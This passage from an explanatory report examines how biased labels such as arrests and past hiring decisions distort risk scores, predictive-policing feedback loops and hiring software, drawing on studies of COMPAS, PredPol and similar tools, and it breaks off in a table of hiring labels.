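Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a small mathematical model. $Z$ is the level of police enforcement in a person's neighbourhood, $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the person's past and future criminal behaviour, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ are past and future arrests:

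$$B_0=\beta Z+U_{B_0}\qquad B_1=\beta Z+U_{B_1}$$

$$A_0=\alpha Z+\gamma B_0+U_{A_0}\qquad A_1=\alpha Z+\gamma B_1+U_{A_1}$$

The $U$ terms stand for everything else that affects each quantity. Enforcement raises arrests directly by $\alpha$, behaviour raises them by $\gamma$, and neighbourhood affects behaviour by $\beta$. The covariance of $U_{B_0}$ and $U_{B_1}$, $\delta$, represents how far people's behaviour persists over time. Every variable is scaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

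They set $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to 0.4, tried different values of $\beta$, and trained two models to predict future arrests. One used past arrests alone and the other used past arrests and neighbourhood. The model with neighbourhood was always better at predicting arrests. When $\beta$ was small, it was worse at predicting behaviour. At $\beta=0$, where neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the equations give these mean squared errors:

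| Prediction based on | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The model with more data forecasts crime less accurately than no model at all. It would also be worse for a court that only needs to rank people, because the correlation between the prediction and future behaviour falls from 0.16 to 0.03.

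The result reverses if neighbourhoods differ enough in crime itself. With these settings, adding neighbourhood reduces the squared error on behaviour once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.38, and improves the ranking once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.28. Both values of $\beta$ are fairly large, not far below the 0.4 by which enforcement raises arrests.

### The theorem and its corollary

The general result doesn't depend on this particular model. As before, $Y$ is the target and $Y'$ the proxy, and both must have finite variance. Let $X$ be the features already in use and $Z$ the ones that a designer might add. The simple prediction is $\hat Y_X=E[Y'\mid X]$ and the fuller one is $\hat Y_{X,Z}=E[Y'\mid X,Z]$. Both are the best possible predictions of the proxy from their features. The theorem gives the difference between their squared errors on the target:

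$$E\big[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2\big]-E\big[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2\big]=\Big(E[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X)]-E[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X,Z)]\Big)-2\,E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},Y\mid X)\big]$$

If the left side is positive, the designer should leave $Z$ out. The large bracket on the right is the improvement in predicting the proxy. It is never negative and, surprisingly, it counts against the fuller model. New information helps to predict arrests by spreading the predictions further apart, but this extra spread only adds error on the target unless it follows real differences in $Y$. The covariance term measures how well it follows them among people with the same $X$. If the average covariance is zero or negative, the simple model is at least as good, and strictly better whenever the two models' predictions differ. In the example with $\beta=0$, the bracket is 0.115 and the covariance term adds 0.047, which together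 account for the gap between 0.98 and 1.14.

The corollary is easier to apply. It covers a single extra feature that enters the prediction linearly, so that $\hat Y_{X,Z}=f(X)+cZ$. The simple model is strictly better on the target if the two predictions differ and either $E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)]=0$ or

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)]\big)=-\,\mathrm{sign}\big(E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)]\big)$$

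Designers should drop a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes up with the proxy and down with the target, or the reverse. This condition is sufficient, but dropping the feature can also help when it isn't met, as it does in the example for values of $\beta$ well above the point where the two signs start to agree.

Among people with the same past arrests, the covariance between neighbourhood and future arrests in the policing model is never negative, but the covariance between neighbourhood and future behaviour is $-\alpha\gamma\delta$ when $\beta=0$. This second covariance is negative because past arrests depend on both enforcement and behaviour, so people who live under heavier enforcement must on average have done less to end up with the same arrest record.

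A designer can calculate the covariance with arrests from ordinary records, but has to assume the sign of the covariance with crime because nobody has recorded $Y$. The more familiar reason for leaving neighbourhood out of a risk score is fairness. Accuracy alone is also a reason here, but that reason depends on an assumption about crime that the arrest data can't confirm.

The problem comes from systematic error in the label, not random error. A result in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' supplement covers a label that equals the target plus random noise, $Y'=Y+S$, where $S$ is independent of all the features. For example, a clerk might miscount offences as often for one kind of person as for another. This noise shifts every prediction by the same constant, $E[S]$, so extra features never make the best prediction worse on the target, and the usual advice to add data holds.

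### Tests on felony cases and patients

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then tried the idea on real records of 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They included only people listed as Black or non-Hispanic White. Their simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The fuller model also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with disproportionately many arrests. Many risk scores in use resemble the simple model, since they include past arrests but not location.

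The rearrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the reoffending. They gave each person a chance of committing a future offence equal to

$$\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\Big(-1-\tfrac{1}{100}\,\mathrm{age}+\tfrac12 A_0+\rho Z\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability, and $\rho$ is the assumed link between a high-policing area and crime among people of the same age with the same number of arrests. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance is about 43% outside such an area. Inside one, it is 21% if $\rho=-1$ and 67% if $\rho=1$.

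They judged each model by how often it scored a random person who reoffended above a random person who didn't. The simple model did better when $\rho$ was negative, and the fuller model did better when $\rho$ was sufficiently positive. The test confirms that the choice of features can matter with a realistic mix of ages and arrest records, but a court can't use it to decide between the models, because the researchers set $\rho$ themselves. They also set the effects of age and past arrests to resemble those in a regression on rearrest. If young people are easier to catch, for example, the simulated offences will share that bias. A district with many arrests may have more crime, more police or both, so even the sign of $\rho$ is debatable.

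In medicine, the true target is sometimes recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed data from a study of software that selects patients for extra care. Such software often predicts medical spending as a proxy for medical need, although equally sick patients can have very different access to care. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 features and a simpler one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. They counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had. The public version of the data contains artificial records that imitate the real ones, but the measure of need doesn't depend on a guess like $\rho$. The result is therefore better evidence than the felony test that leaving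 out features can help in practice, though it concerns spending and illness rather than arrests and crime.

### Scores compared with estimated crimes

Most scores count past arrests or convictions, so policing still affects them even if they leave out neighbourhood. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the size of this effect. They couldn't include COMPAS because its formula is secret, so they chose four scales with published formulas, none of which uses race, and calculated scores for 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas.

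The researchers first estimated how many offences each group committed by dividing its arrests by the share of offences that lead to arrest. If police made 100 arrests for some offence in a group and 5% of such offences lead to an arrest, the group committed about 2,000. They did this for each type of offence and each combination of age, sex and race. For drug offences and drink-driving, they took the arrest rates from a national survey that asks people what offences they have committed and whether police arrested them. For property and violent crime, they used the victim survey. They then assigned the unrecorded offences at random within each group, giving more to people who already had arrests for the same kind of crime.

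Finally, they compared the scores of Black and White people of the same sex and broad age group, matching them first on arrests and then on both arrests and estimated offences. The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores were higher, as a percentage of each scale's full range.

| Scale | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
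| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The largest gap is about half a point, on the Virginia scale, which runs from 0 to 5. The gaps in the first column are small because people with similar arrests get similar scores, whatever crimes they committed. Checking the scales only against arrest records would therefore show little sign of bias. When the researchers matched people on estimated crimes, the Black people tended to have more arrests for the same amount of crime, and the scales counted those arrests, which raised their scores. The increase was greater for men than for women, and for women under 30 it was mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

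These results depend on assumptions about invented crimes. Zilka and colleagues varied how many unrecorded offences they assigned and how much more likely people with earlier arrests were to be assigned them. The gaps between Black and White people remained fairly stable, but the results for Hispanic people did not. The arrest rates are a weaker part of the analysis, because the researchers applied national rates to a single county. When they multiplied the rates for Black people by five, the gaps roughly doubled. They did not try lower rates, on the grounds that a smaller disparity would do less harm. Lower rates are realistic, though, because police in some places arrest a smaller share of Black offenders than of White offenders for robbery and assault. The drug survey also relies on people to admit what they did, so any racial difference in candour would affect the result.

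Zilka and colleagues matched people on estimated past crime and showed that these scales probably give different scores to people with similar pasts. They did not observe who reoffended, so the comparison also cannot establish whether the higher scores were wrong as predictions.

### A causal claim about race

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reanalyse ProPublica's data and argue that race causes higher COMPAS scores, and that making such scores fairer need not reduce the accuracy that matters.

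Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimated the effect of race on risk scores by three methods. The first weights people so that the Black and non-Black groups are similar on average. The second compares matched pairs of similar people. The third, a causal forest, uses machine learning to sort people into groups with similar characteristics and compares scores within each group. They report that the average Black person gets a score 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar non-Black people.

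It isn't clear what these percentages mean. The estimates behind them run from 0.124 to 0.190. The article describes the outcome as the score from 1 to 10, which averages about 3.6 in these data, so 0.19 of a point would be about 5% of the average. If the outcome was instead a high or low rating, as in other parts of the analysis, 0.19 would mean 19 percentage points.

All three methods assume that among people with the same characteristics the researchers adjusted for, nothing else that affects the score differs by race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. Their list of variables includes age, sex, marital status, custody status and the agency that did the assessment, but not the number of prior arrests, current charge, education or employment.

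These omissions matter because COMPAS doesn't take race as an input. Two people with identical inputs get identical scores, so an analysis that adjusted for every input would find no racial gap. Any remaining gap must come from inputs that the analysis left out or measured badly, and prior arrests are an obvious candidate. The same reasoning applies to ProPublica's 45%, although that regression did adjust for prior crimes.

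Race may still have caused the gap through policing, if police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour and those arrests raise their scores. But comparing the scores of similar people can't establish this, because the claim is about how people came to have their records. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite separate evidence of biased arrests. They also point out that their estimate resembles an 11% racial gap that another study found in pretrial detention, and they call this a strong indication that biased arrests are responsible. The resemblance is weak evidence, because a gap in scores and a gap in detention are different quantities, and either could have other causes.

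The analysis may also adjust for too much. It controls for the recommended level of supervision, which presumably depends partly on the COMPAS score, so holding it fixed would hide some of any real gap. Leaving out prior arrests could make the gap look too large. These errors may push the estimate in opposite directions, which makes it hard to use even as an upper or lower limit.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that AI makes the bias in its data worse. They trained a regression to reproduce COMPAS's high and low ratings. The ratio they used to compare the two racial groups, where 1 would mean equality, fell from 0.48 in the original ratings to 0.38 in the predictions. A yes-or-no prediction can produce this effect by itself. If 60% of defendants with a given profile are rated high, a model that picks the more likely rating for each of them will rate them all high. This exaggeration would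 matter to a court that used such a model, but it comes from turning probabilities into two categories and would happen even with an unbiased label.

### Accuracy on rearrest and accuracy on crime

Their argument about accuracy is stronger. Critics of fairness constraints say that a constrained model makes more mistakes, and that courts using it will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the critics use rearrest to measure those mistakes. If rearrest partly reflects where police look, then some of the lost accuracy was in predicting policing rather than crime. The example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues shows that this can happen. In it, leaving out neighbourhood raises the error in predicting arrests from 0.84 to 0.95 but lowers the error in predicting behaviour from 1.14 to 0.98.

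This may not have happened in Broward County. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai required a model to rate Black people and others as high risk at nearly the same rate, then checked its ratings against rearrests within two years. The model did so by rating almost nobody as high risk: 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others, down from 218 and 82 without the requirement. The number of people rated low risk but later rearrested rose from 231 to 421. Label bias is a poor defence of that increase. Police may well have missed crimes by other people, but this doesn't make the additional 190 people innocent. Unless many of the arrests were wrongful, most of these people had committed some offence, though perhaps one too minor for a judge to care about.

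A constraint requiring similar error rates did much better. Even measured against rearrest, the number of correct predictions for the 621 Black defendants barely changed, from 463 to 461. The number rated high risk who were not rearrested fell from 96 to 27, while the number rated low risk who were rearrested rose from 62 to 133. Which kind of mistake is worse depends on how a court weighs needless detention against further crime.

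Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that a fairness constraint does not reduce public safety as long as it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests. To use this rule, a court would have to know the size and direction of the bias for the offences it wants to prevent. A correction that suits drug offences could make scores for robbery and assault less accurate.

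## How patrols guided by arrest data change that data

A risk score trained on rearrest uses records that police made before anyone built the model, whereas software that tells police where to patrol changes the records it uses. Officers go where its map sends them and record the crimes they find, and those records help produce the next map. Researchers call this a *feedback loop* because decisions based on a model shape the data the model learns from next. The loop could sustain an error in the crime record, or even enlarge it, without any change in how much crime people commit.

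### From past incidents to the next patrol

Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol, the best-studied of these systems, from a model of earthquake aftershocks. They assumed that a burglary, like an earthquake, temporarily raises the chance of a second one nearby.

The software divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block. It uses the type, place and time of each recorded incident and nothing about the people involved. For each square $i$, it estimates the rate of incidents at time $t$:

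$$\lambda_i(t)=\mu_i+\sum_{t_{ij}<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_{ij})}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the square's long-term background rate and the $t_{ij}$ are the times of its past incidents. Each incident immediately raises the rate by $\theta\omega$, and this increase fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The increase adds up to $\theta$ over time, so if $\theta$ is 0.2, every five incidents lead on average to one more in the same square.

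The software then ranks the squares, and officers get a map of the top-ranked ones before each shift. In a Los Angeles trial, each police division had 20 squares a day. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) studied a city where each district had 24 per shift. PredPol advised officers to spend about six minutes an hour in the squares. The crimes they record there go into the next forecast.

The formula has no term for patrols, so a drug deal that an officer sees because she followed the map to that corner counts as much as a burglary that a resident reported by phone.

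### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this process to one officer, two areas and an urn of balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball represents one in area B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, the officer spends the day in the matching area, and the ball goes back into the urn. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability $\lambda_A$ in area A and $\lambda_B$ in area B, another ball of the same colour is added.

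The aim is to give each area the same share of patrols as it has of crime. Ensign and colleagues made this as easy as they could by assuming that officers find crime at its true rate in any area they visit, with no prejudice and no difference in catch rates between areas.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime, and the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any day in either one. The urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol area A more. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer goes to A about 600 times and finds 60 crimes, and goes to B about 400 times and finds 40. The urn now holds 120 red balls and 80 black ones, and the 100 new finds seem to confirm that A has 60% of the crime.

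When crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols in area A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the share usually ends within ten percentage points of 60%. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. But the average of the distribution is the starting share, so with equal crime rates the loop tends to preserve an old imbalance rather than increase it.

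Ensign and colleagues proved that if crime rates in the two areas differ at all, the share of patrols sent to the area with more crime tends to 100% in their model. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second area should get about 52% of patrols, but it eventually gets all of them. More visits to an area lead to more recorded crime there, which leads to more visits, so a small difference in crime compounds.

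The theorem says nothing about how long this takes, and the answer depends on what happens to old records. Luck aside, the numbers of balls in the urn follow

$$\frac{n_A}{n_A^{(0)}}=\left(\frac{n_B}{n_B^{(0)}}\right)^{\lambda_A/\lambda_B}$$

where the superscript marks the starting numbers. Take two busier areas, where a day's patrol finds 10 crimes in A and 11 in B, and start with 500 balls of each colour. For B's share of patrols to reach 75%, the urn needs about 118 million balls, which would take some 30,000 years. No police department need worry about that.

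PredPol, however, trains on a limited window of recent data. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The urn then stays small, so new findings count for more, and B's share reaches 75% in a little over three years on the same calculation, though individual runs would vary widely around that. In this model, discarding old records makes the loop dangerous within a few years, even though it might seem to remove past bias.

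The simulations used figures from Oakland, California, and chose where to send patrols by drawing balls from an urn. The two areas with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and their assumed crime rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. A fair split, in proportion to those rates, would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share moved towards 100%.

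### Throwing away some of what police find

Ensign and colleagues proposed a simple correction. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball, and a ball for the new crime goes into the urn only if the second ball is a different colour from the first. The more often police visit an area, the more of their findings there the correction discards.

In the example with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the officer still finds about 60 crimes in A and 40 in B over 1,000 days. But each crime in A now has a 40% chance of being kept, and each crime in B a 60% chance. Both come to 24, so the urn gains equal numbers of red and black balls and drifts towards an even split. In general, the chances of adding a red and a black ball on a given day are

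$$\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}\,\lambda_A\,\frac{n_B}{n_A+n_B}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\lambda_B\,\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}$$

Both expressions contain the same two fractions, so the ratio of the expressions is $\lambda_A:\lambda_B$ whatever the urn contains. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

The correction changes only the software's inputs, so a police department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's published algorithm. They ran 300 year-long simulations, training the algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of simulated Oakland data. Without the correction, the split of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. With it, the split still fluctuated, but around the correct value.

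The correction works only under two conditions. First, every area must have some chance of a visit, because reweighting can't recover crimes from a place where police never go. In the simulations, a weighted coin toss chose the area, but a map of the 20 highest-ranked squares assigns no patrols to the others. Second, officers must find crime equally easily in both areas. If they search twice as many people in A as in B when both have the same amount of crime, the corrected urn will settle at two to one. The correction removes the effect of where police go but leaves any label bias that comes from what they do there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail once recorded crime stops tracking real crime.

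### Crimes that residents report

So far every ball has represented a crime that an officer discovered. Real crime data also contain incidents that residents report, and a burglary victim will phone the police whether or not a patrol was in the street that day. Ensign and colleagues therefore added these reports, which arrive from both areas every day, to the urn and gave reported and discovered crimes separate weights.

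The table shows their formula's results for two pairs of areas. Each percentage is the long-run share of patrols that go to the area with more crime.

| Weight on residents' reports | Crime rates 11% and 10% | Crime rates 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 91% |
| 50% | 54% | 73% |
| All (the correct share) | 52% | 67% |

Crime reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it, as Ensign and colleagues concluded. They stress that the remaining loop does the most damage where crime rates differ, which is where a forecast would be useful. The table also supports a milder reading, since with equal weights the patrols are off by two points in one case and six in the other, far less than in a runaway loop.

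All of this depends on reports following true crime rates, but victims report some kinds of crime far more often than others. Ensign and colleagues also suspected that police presence affects how much people report, in which case reports would be part of the feedback loop too.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland figures come from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), the study that made this problem widely known. Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with actual crime. They chose drug offences because people report their drug use in a public health survey that doesn't involve the police.

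They built a synthetic population of Oakland, a set of imaginary residents who match the real ones in each neighbourhood in number, age, race and other traits. They used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many of these residents used illegal drugs. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two mostly non-White and low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

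Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

The software produced this result from historical data, and nothing it flagged changed the next day's input. The result therefore isn't evidence of a feedback loop, though people often cite it that way. The disparity was already in the police records, and the algorithm reproduced it.

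In a separate run, Lum and Isaac tested feedback by increasing the number of crimes observed in each flagged square by 20% and feeding the extra crimes into the following days' forecasts. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. So the algorithm responds to discovered crime as we would expect from the urn model. But Lum and Isaac chose the 20% figure themselves, and officers in Oakland never followed these maps.

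The vendor, PredPol, said its product did not work this way. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, that the company advises police not to include offences without a clear victim, such as drug crimes, because officers have discretion over them. PredPol's founders also stressed that such software mostly uses crimes that the public reports, like burglary and robbery, rather than arrests.

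Lum answered these points in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The Oakland data were crime reports, including reports of incidents that led to no arrest. She and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare the police data with a source outside the police, and they meant their argument to cover any software that uses police records without correcting them. Residents of different neighbourhoods may also report crime at different rates, so using reports instead of arrests would not guarantee a fair sample.

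Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live doesn't reliably show where drug crimes happen. Lum replied that most drug use takes place indoors, and that about 65% of the incidents in the data were for possession rather than dealing. She added that the feedback run doesn't depend on the map of users.

Her answer is convincing on bias in the records but less so on the feedback loop. Burglary reports may well be a skewed sample of burglaries, but patrols don't create them the way they create drug arrests, and in the urn model that difference matters a great deal. The vendor's defence also has a weakness, because police departments chose the crime types, and The Markup found that some used the software for drug crime. In Piscataway, New Jersey, it produced nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences.

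### The Los Angeles trial

To detect a feedback loop in a real city, a researcher would need to know where officers went, which incidents they added to the record, and how much crime there would have been anyway. Each of the main studies of PredPol in use had only some of this information.

The most rigorously designed study is a trial in Los Angeles that PredPol's founders helped to run. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses the trial to study arrests. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. Officers didn't know which method was used. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

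Black, Latino and White people made up similar shares of arrests on algorithm days and analyst days, with no statistically significant difference across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were also about the same, but police made roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions, but in Foothill they were lower on algorithm days (8.5%) than on analyst days (14.9%).

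The adjustment for crime isn't fully reassuring, because it divides arrests by recorded crimes of every kind, and a patrol that discovers an offence and arrests someone adds to both numbers. If patrols were uncovering extra crime in the algorithm's boxes, arrests could double while arrests per crime stayed level.

The trial is good evidence that, day by day, the algorithm did not change the racial mix of arrests compared with the analysts who had been doing the job. It can't show that either method was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It also couldn't have detected a feedback loop, for a reason they don't discuss. A loop builds up in the crime record over months, and the algorithm's days and the analysts' days both added to the same record. Any distortion that grew during the trial would have affected both sets of maps. To detect a loop, police would have had to use algorithmic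 maps in some divisions and not others, long enough to compare how their records developed.

Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to reported property crime. They write that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses data on arrests or offences over which officers have discretion.

The Markup describes another study from 2018, led by one of PredPol's founders, which found that the software would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents to 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the software less accurate. The company did not adopt it, arguing that doing so would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

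### When patrols prevent crime

The urn model leaves out the main reason for sending police to a high-crime area, which is that their presence may deter crime. If it does, patrols reduce the number of recorded incidents by preventing some crimes, as well as increasing it by detecting others.

Jabri measured both effects in an American city or county of more than a million people, which she agreed not to name. In November 2019 its police added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes that PredPol used to choose the boxes. The software kept calculating the old list of boxes in the background, but officers no longer received it. Jabri could therefore compare squares on the old list before officers stopped receiving it with squares on it afterwards. She adjusted for recent crime, lasting differences between squares, and whether a square was also on the new list.

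| Incidents per 1,000 boxes per day shift | Average in boxes | Estimated effect of sending the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.49 | +0.58 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%. It also fell in the surrounding squares, so offenders had apparently not just moved there. Calls about gunfire rose, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. The rise in traffic incidents was only marginally significant, but it makes sense, since a traffic offence is usually recorded only if someone sees it.

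The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, the record shows less burglary in the patrolled squares, their scores fall and the software directs patrols elsewhere. Like the pneumonia patients with asthma, the squares then look safer than they would be without the extra attention. The loop runs the other way for gunfire, and the software's inputs included shots-fired calls. On Jabri's figures, patrols probably removed more incidents from the software's data than they added, so the loop in this city may have damped itself overall. Traffic incidents were not an input. If a department included them, or drug offences, its loop would be much closer to the urn model.

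When officers received a box, arrests for serious violent crime in that box and the squares around it fell for White people but not for Black people, a statistically significant difference. Arrests of Black people after traffic incidents appeared to rise, though the evidence for this is weaker. These arrests didn't feed back into PredPol, but they did enter the criminal records that courts use to calculate risk scores.

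Jabri had no data on where officers went, so she estimated the effects of putting a box on the map, and patrols may have ignored many of the boxes. She also didn't study how the extra or missing incidents affected later maps. Her study measures one link in the loop, from patrols to records, and measures it better than a simulation could.

### Millions of predictions

In 2021 The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had left on an unprotected server, covering 38 American cities and counties. It compared the number of predictions for each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, with who lived there.

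In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted block groups had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 28, the least-targeted block groups had a higher share of White residents. Low-income households were also concentrated in the areas the predictions targeted. Within the typical place, the relationship was weak, with a median correlation between predictions and population share of 0.16 for Black residents and −0.26 for White residents.

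MacDonald replied that if some areas received more predictions, it was because people there reported more crime. The Markup's data can't be used to tell whether he was right, because they contain no independent measure of crime. In all 11 departments that supplied arrest records, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per person, but that would be true whether the software had found the areas with the most crime or the areas where police already spent their time.

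The Markup also looked for an effect on arrests and didn't find one. Arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction, and the weekly correlation between predictions and arrests was weak. This may be because officers ignored the predictions. Nearly every department refused to say how its officers had responded, but records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed that officers there responded to fewer than 2% of predictions. Those records may be incomplete, but if they are roughly right, there was no feedback loop in Plainfield, because officers followed too few predictions to change the data.

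### Loops that run through a person

Some systems rank people instead of places, and each visit to a person on the list gives police a chance to record something new about them. Lum and Isaac begin their article with Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old from Chicago with no violent record. A police commander visited him to warn him against committing crimes because he was on a "heat list" of about 400 people. In Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people whom the office's tools had flagged as likely offenders. The Markup, citing an investigation by the *Tampa Bay Times*, reports that at least one in ten people on the sheriff's list were minors, many with only one or two arrests.

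An arrest can also change what someone does next. *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, describes a study by the epidemiologist Seth Prins of 500 boys from Pittsburgh's public schools. Researchers followed the boys from age 7 to 28. In each survey, they asked the boys about their attitudes to stealing, fighting and drug selling, how often they did these things, and how many of their friends did. All three measures went up after each arrest or conviction. Risk assessments use the same kinds of information to predict who will be arrested again.

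Prins adjusted for family, school, neighbourhood and mental health, and in some models for any stable trait of the boy, measured or not. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the boys police arrested had always been more delinquent. But a change in a boy's life, such as a new group of friends, could still have led to both the arrest and the later answers.

If the effect is causal, it differs from the one in the urn, where extra patrols in area A change the record of crime but not crime itself. An arrest that pushes a boy towards delinquency changes his behaviour, so a higher score after the arrest may be an accurate prediction. Better data would not remove this loop, because the arrest helped to raise the target, his actual risk, along with the label.

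### Where police use these tools

Many American police departments that bought PredPol have stopped using it. Santa Cruz, California, one of its first customers, banned predictive policing in 2020, and Los Angeles dropped the software the same year. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had stopped using it. They mostly complained about its usefulness. One police chief called it clunky, and a Massachusetts department saw no point in paying for reports of a shoplifting problem it already knew about. Only one, in Elgin, Illinois, raised concerns about racial disparities. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

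The approach has outlasted the company. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), from a think tank that favours limited government, still calls place-based prediction a natural extension of sending patrols to known hot spots, provided police check that it works. Federal agencies have also moved towards predictions about people. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a September 2026 report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial records and pass names to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any particular crime; these stops also produce records.

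Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that uses only a person's profile to predict whether they will offend, but the ban does not cover forecasts that are only about places. EU governments also profile people outside policing, particularly to detect benefit fraud. Sweden suspended one such system in November 2025 after investigations found that it wrongly flagged marginalised groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

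Britain is expanding its use of crime forecasts. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 police forces had used crime prediction, 32 of them to predict where crime would happen. That August, the UK government announced plans for an AI-supported, real-time crime map of England and Wales, to be in use by 2030. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the locations of past incidents. The first phase had £4 million to produce prototypes by April 2026, according to Government Transformation's *Government launches £4m AI mapping challenge to predict crime*. *UKRI launch a £50m research and innovation programme*, from the police service's science website, says the next phase will develop the national map.

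Police already send extra patrols to more than 230 knife-crime hotspots, according to the Home Office's *More than 80,000 knives taken off the streets*, though it does not say that software chose them. The crimes planned for the national map include theft, which victims can report, and knife crime, which includes carrying a knife. Police mostly find hidden knives by searching people, so if the map counts these finds, it will need a record of where officers searched.

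## How past hiring decisions stand in for merit

An arrest usually follows an offence. Many of the records employers keep about job applicants are further from the target than arrests are, because they show the employer's decisions rather than how well anyone worked. An employer that wants software to find good applicants has to choose one of its records as the label, and each mixes ability with something else.

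### What makes an employee "good"

Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that developers cannot search data for "good" employees until they define "good" by one measurable property. Reasonable people will disagree about which property to use, and the choice can hurt some groups more than others.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, uses lateness as an example. Suppose a company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people may live further from work and arrive late more often because of traffic or unreliable buses. If people from immigrant families are poorer on average, this definition will count against them, even if they are better than their colleagues at everything else. Perfectly accurate timekeeping would not prevent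 this, because the harm comes from treating punctuality as merit.

Most employers have several labels to choose from:

| Label | What it reflects besides ability |
|---|---|
| Shortlisted | The recruiter's taste in résumés, and who else applied |
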